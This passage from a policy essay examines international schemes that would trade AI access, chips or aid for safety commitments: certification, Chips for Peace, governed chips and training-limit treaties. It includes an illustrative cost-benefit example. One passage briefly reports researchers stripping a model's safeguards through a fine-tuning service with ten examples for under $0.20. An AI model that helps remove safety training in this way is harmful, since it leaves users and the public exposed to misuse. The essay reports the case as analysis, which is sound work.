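Other designs rely on trade rather than aid. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) observed that developers may be unwilling to export powerful technology to countries with unsuitable rules. Good regulation could therefore improve a country's access even without a treaty.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies, as meeting minimum standards. In one version, each state would license frontier models trained with more than about 10^24 calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to account for every such chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

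Certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling chips to those states. Aviation works similarly. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country whose oversight falls short.

Agreements often fail because nobody wants the trouble of punishing a violator. As one option, Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could, after some lead time, require certified states to write the trade bans into their own laws. Punishment would then be automatic unless a government acted to prevent it. The weakness is that the system depends on a few large markets, and if one left, others might follow.

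The training threshold needs updating, as was expected in the proposal. The threshold is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and far more models exceed it now than in 2023. The larger difficulties are that no certifying organisation exists and that the United States, whose market would matter most, rejects global governance of AI.

For a developing country, certification is also a threat, because it mostly lets the country keep trade it already has. The import ban would barely affect a country that exports no AI products, but losing access to chips could hurt it badly.

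### Chips in return for rules

Chips are the obvious thing to withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that chips are physical objects made by very few companies, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain among states in which members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep the most dangerous capabilities away from non-members. The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute to benefit sharing, which would compensate other members for the burden of regulation. Recipients could choose from benefits including subsidised models, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. Inspectors from a central body would check compliance, members would review each other, and powerful members would also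 use their intelligence services to detect violations. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe wanted the United States and its democratic allies to lead, and left open whether China could join. A year later, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposed a simpler rule under which states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import any advanced chips.

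The United States briefly had a worldwide system of conditional access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped the computing power that companies could export to many countries and offered easier terms to approved data centres. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. It was meant mainly to control where chips went and who could use them, so a country could have complied without testing any models. But it showed that American officials could write detailed conditions for much of the world.

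Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, would build the conditions into the chips. Tamper-resistant modules would record large training runs, prevent unauthorised copying of the most capable models, and check in regularly with a licensing authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some capability but keep running. Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur would carry out the checks, so that rich countries would not be the only inspectors. Development banks or special funds could pay for the first projects, in hospitals, schools and farm advice.

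This design is the most detailed about what a developing country would need, but much of the technology isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at the required standard, including meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a developer followed the rules. Older chips without modules would also stay in use for years.

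### Treaties that limit training

Newer drafts go further and would stop some development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and ban research towards superintelligence. Members would keep today's beneficial AI applications. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on this approach. Under its proposal, states would move all large chip clusters into monitored data centres, and only those centres would receive new chips.

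These proposals give poor countries little reason to sign, since those countries already have access to current AI applications. Their main gain would be protection from a catastrophe, and they would have that protection even if they did not sign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that under most such proposals the limits would eventually end, because restrictions also delay AI's benefits. A country that accepted aid in exchange for joining would want to know whether the aid would end with the limits.

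| Proposal | Benefit | Commitment | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional sharing (Dennis and colleagues) | Resources, access or money | Taking part in safety agreements | Left open | Loss of the benefit |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Trade in AI and chips; help with monitoring | Licensing of models, developers and data centres | International AI Organization | Import bans and export controls |
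| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | A menu of aid and access | Frontier regulation and non-proliferation | Inspectors and other members | Expulsion; loss of hardware and software |
| Governed chips (Gomes) | Chips and funded pilot projects | Records of large training runs; regular check-ins | Regional authorities | Reduced chip capability |
| Training limits (*The Closing Window*) | Continued supply of chips; lower risk | No training above a threshold | International monitors | No new chips outside monitored sites |

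### A worked example

Suppose a middle-income country has a few AI companies, none of them near the frontier, and is considering a scheme that combines these designs. The figures are illustrative.

| Item | Value to the country, $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Computing time in a monitored data centre abroad | +60 |
| Closed models for hospitals and ministries | +25 |
| Staff and training for an AI safety office | +15 |
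| Running the regulator | −12 |
| Companies' testing and reporting | −8 |
| Data-centre business lost to countries with looser rules | −30 |
| Net gain | +50 |

At $2 per processor-hour, the computing time would keep about 3,400 processors running around the clock. In return, parliament must pass a law requiring licences for large training runs and for every data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The regulator must report twice a year where those chips are and who has used them for large projects, and must report serious incidents within three days. The country loses customers who refuse monitoring. It also loses some freedom to change its own AI laws, a loss the table doesn't give a dollar value.

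Leaving would save the country $50 million but forfeit $100 million in benefits. It would therefore leave if a rival supplier offered more than $50 million a year in unconditional help. If members also imposed trade restrictions that cost a departing country $40 million, the rival would have to offer more than $90 million.

If a free open-weight model can do most of what the closed models do, so that access to them is worth only $5 million, the scheme's net gain falls to $30 million. A smaller rival offer would then be enough to outweigh it.

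The form of the benefit matters even more. Suppose the country receives its own processors instead of computing time abroad, and they are worth the same $60 million a year. Once they arrive, it keeps that benefit even if it leaves. Leaving would then lose it only $40 million and save it $50 million, so it would do better by leaving even without a rival offer. O'Keefe warned that a state could defect "but still walk away with shared assets".

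Chips that need a renewable licence could solve the problem. If the chips ran at half speed after the country left, it would lose another $30 million, so it would be better off staying. But the licensing authority could also slow the chips down during an unrelated dispute, so the country would have good reason to want a regional body to control the licences.

The payers must also keep their promise, because the country loses by complying if they deliver less than half of the benefits. If the help costs the payers as much as it is worth to the recipient, helping 30 such countries would cost $3 billion every year, as much as Guterres wanted for the whole UN fund.

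### Fairness and old resentments

Safety conditions on AI access would remind many governments of the loans that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank made in the 1980s and 1990s, which required indebted countries to cut spending and sell state companies. Many people in those countries still regard the terms as an attack on their independence.

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a powerful state could use access to AI as leverage. It could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. Or it could wait until another country's hospitals relied on its models, then threaten to cut off access. Even well-meant safety rules can leave a lasting hierarchy, as they did between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

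A scheme could reduce its resemblance to conditional lending by requiring only rules that address the dangers of the shared technology. It could require data centres to report large training runs, for example, but not to use only the donor's cloud service. The rules should also bind the states that supply the technology. Lenders never had to follow the programmes they prescribed, whereas under Chips for Peace the United States would have to regulate its own developers first. O'Keefe also wants likely recipients to lead in deciding which benefits to request.

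These answers are reasonable, but they make it harder to win US government support for the bargain. Certification would also still carry a threat, since a country that refuses could lose access to chips it used to buy freely.

### Whether the exchange would improve safety

Sharing AI could spread the danger that the safety rules are meant to contain. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described this as a dilemma for American policy. Demand for chips and models gives the United States influence over undecided states, but meeting that demand gives more actors access to powerful systems. Dennis and colleagues accept that the added harm could outweigh the benefits.

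The effect on safety depends on what is shared. Sharing AI profits could reduce what states lose by falling behind in a technological race, and so give them less reason to take risks, while sharing the technology could encourage risk-taking by bringing a lagging state close enough to the front to try to win. Suppliers can limit misuse by keeping models on their own servers, or by sharing narrow tools for medicine and farming. Keeping a model on the supplier's servers gives only partial protection if customers are allowed to retrain it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of an older OpenAI model through the company's retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20.

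It may also seem pointless to offer AI access in exchange for safety commitments from countries without frontier developers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that NATO's members and China sign, while some states with much less capability stay outside. If such an agreement can work, most of the G77 has little to offer in return for access.

Abungu and colleagues would answer that data centres and modified models can make a country matter even if it trains no frontier models. Chip smuggling is another reason such a country can matter. According to Gomes, American prosecutors broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. A country with a busy port can therefore make a valuable promise to track chips and stop illegal resale. But these arguments justify offering benefits in exchange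 for particular duties in particular places, not offering 134 governments the same benefits for a general endorsement of AI safety.

Open-weight models are a harder problem for these proposals, because nobody can withhold them once they are released. Their users still need processors, but fewer each year for the same work. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures Gomes cites. Some useful models now run on ordinary computers. Gomes concludes that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards smugglers and unmonitored services.

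Threats to withhold chips will work best on countries that want to train large models or serve millions of users, and poorly on a ministry that needs a decent translation system. This weakness is tolerable while the worst dangers come only from the largest models. *The Closing Window* proposes extending monitoring to small clusters if they could run a catastrophic system, in which case far more people would have to accept inspections.

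### Whether anyone would pay

Benefit sharing has a poor record. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. If a promise is broken after recipients have planned their public services around it, they could be worse off than if it had never been made.

Company profits are no more certain a source of funding. Under a 2019 proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to donating part of any extraordinarily large profits. OpenAI capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent, but abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025. A public fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Its income would grow with the industry, but somebody would have to pay for the shares.

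Chip access avoids most of this problem because suppliers sell the chips. A government that grants a licence spends almost nothing and helps its own exporters. But because the chips are sold, access does little for countries that can't afford them. A scheme for the Gulf could need only licences, while one for the poorest countries would still need donors.

### Help without conditions

Donors could also help without asking for safety commitments in return. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting now with digital infrastructure and with AI applications for health, farming and public services, which carry fewer risks than general-purpose models. Many countries could make little use of a more ambitious offer while so many of their people are offline.

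Another unconditional option is to publish AI systems as digital public goods, which anyone may use and adapt. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) predicts lower costs and wider participation, but also more opportunities for misuse and less clarity about who is accountable. It is unclear who would maintain the systems once the early enthusiasm fades.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, stress that rivalry between the United States and China already shapes how AI's benefits spread. Rivalry would affect unconditional aid too, since donors would still favor friendly countries, but such aid would spare poor countries inspections that do little for anyone's safety. Donors would lose some leverage, but they have little use for it with countries that have few chips and no large developers.

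### Paying for risk assessment

Some help reduces risk whether or not the recipient promises anything. Dennis and colleagues give the example of the United States sharing tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellites from colliding. AI tools for defending computer networks could also be shared, because an attack that starts in one country can spread to others.

Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation they propose could monitor AI companies directly for any state that asked. Small countries would then share inspectors instead of each trying to hire its own. States with frontier developers could have their own regulators do the inspections, since they would worry about foreigners learning trade secrets.

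A similar idea has support in China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a Chinese-convened group of experts, calls for open testing platforms, shared test data and a common set of tools for national regulators. It presents the tools as support for regulators, not as a reward for accepting rules. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University co-led the group and also helped write the certification proposal.

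In the worked example, the safety office accounts for $15 million of the $100 million package. If the country left the scheme, payers would have reason to keep funding only this item, because the office's staff could still report incidents and warn others about a dangerous model. But developers would have to let the staff test models before release. The governments that can require this are mainly those of the United States and China, so the most important commitment would have to come from them.
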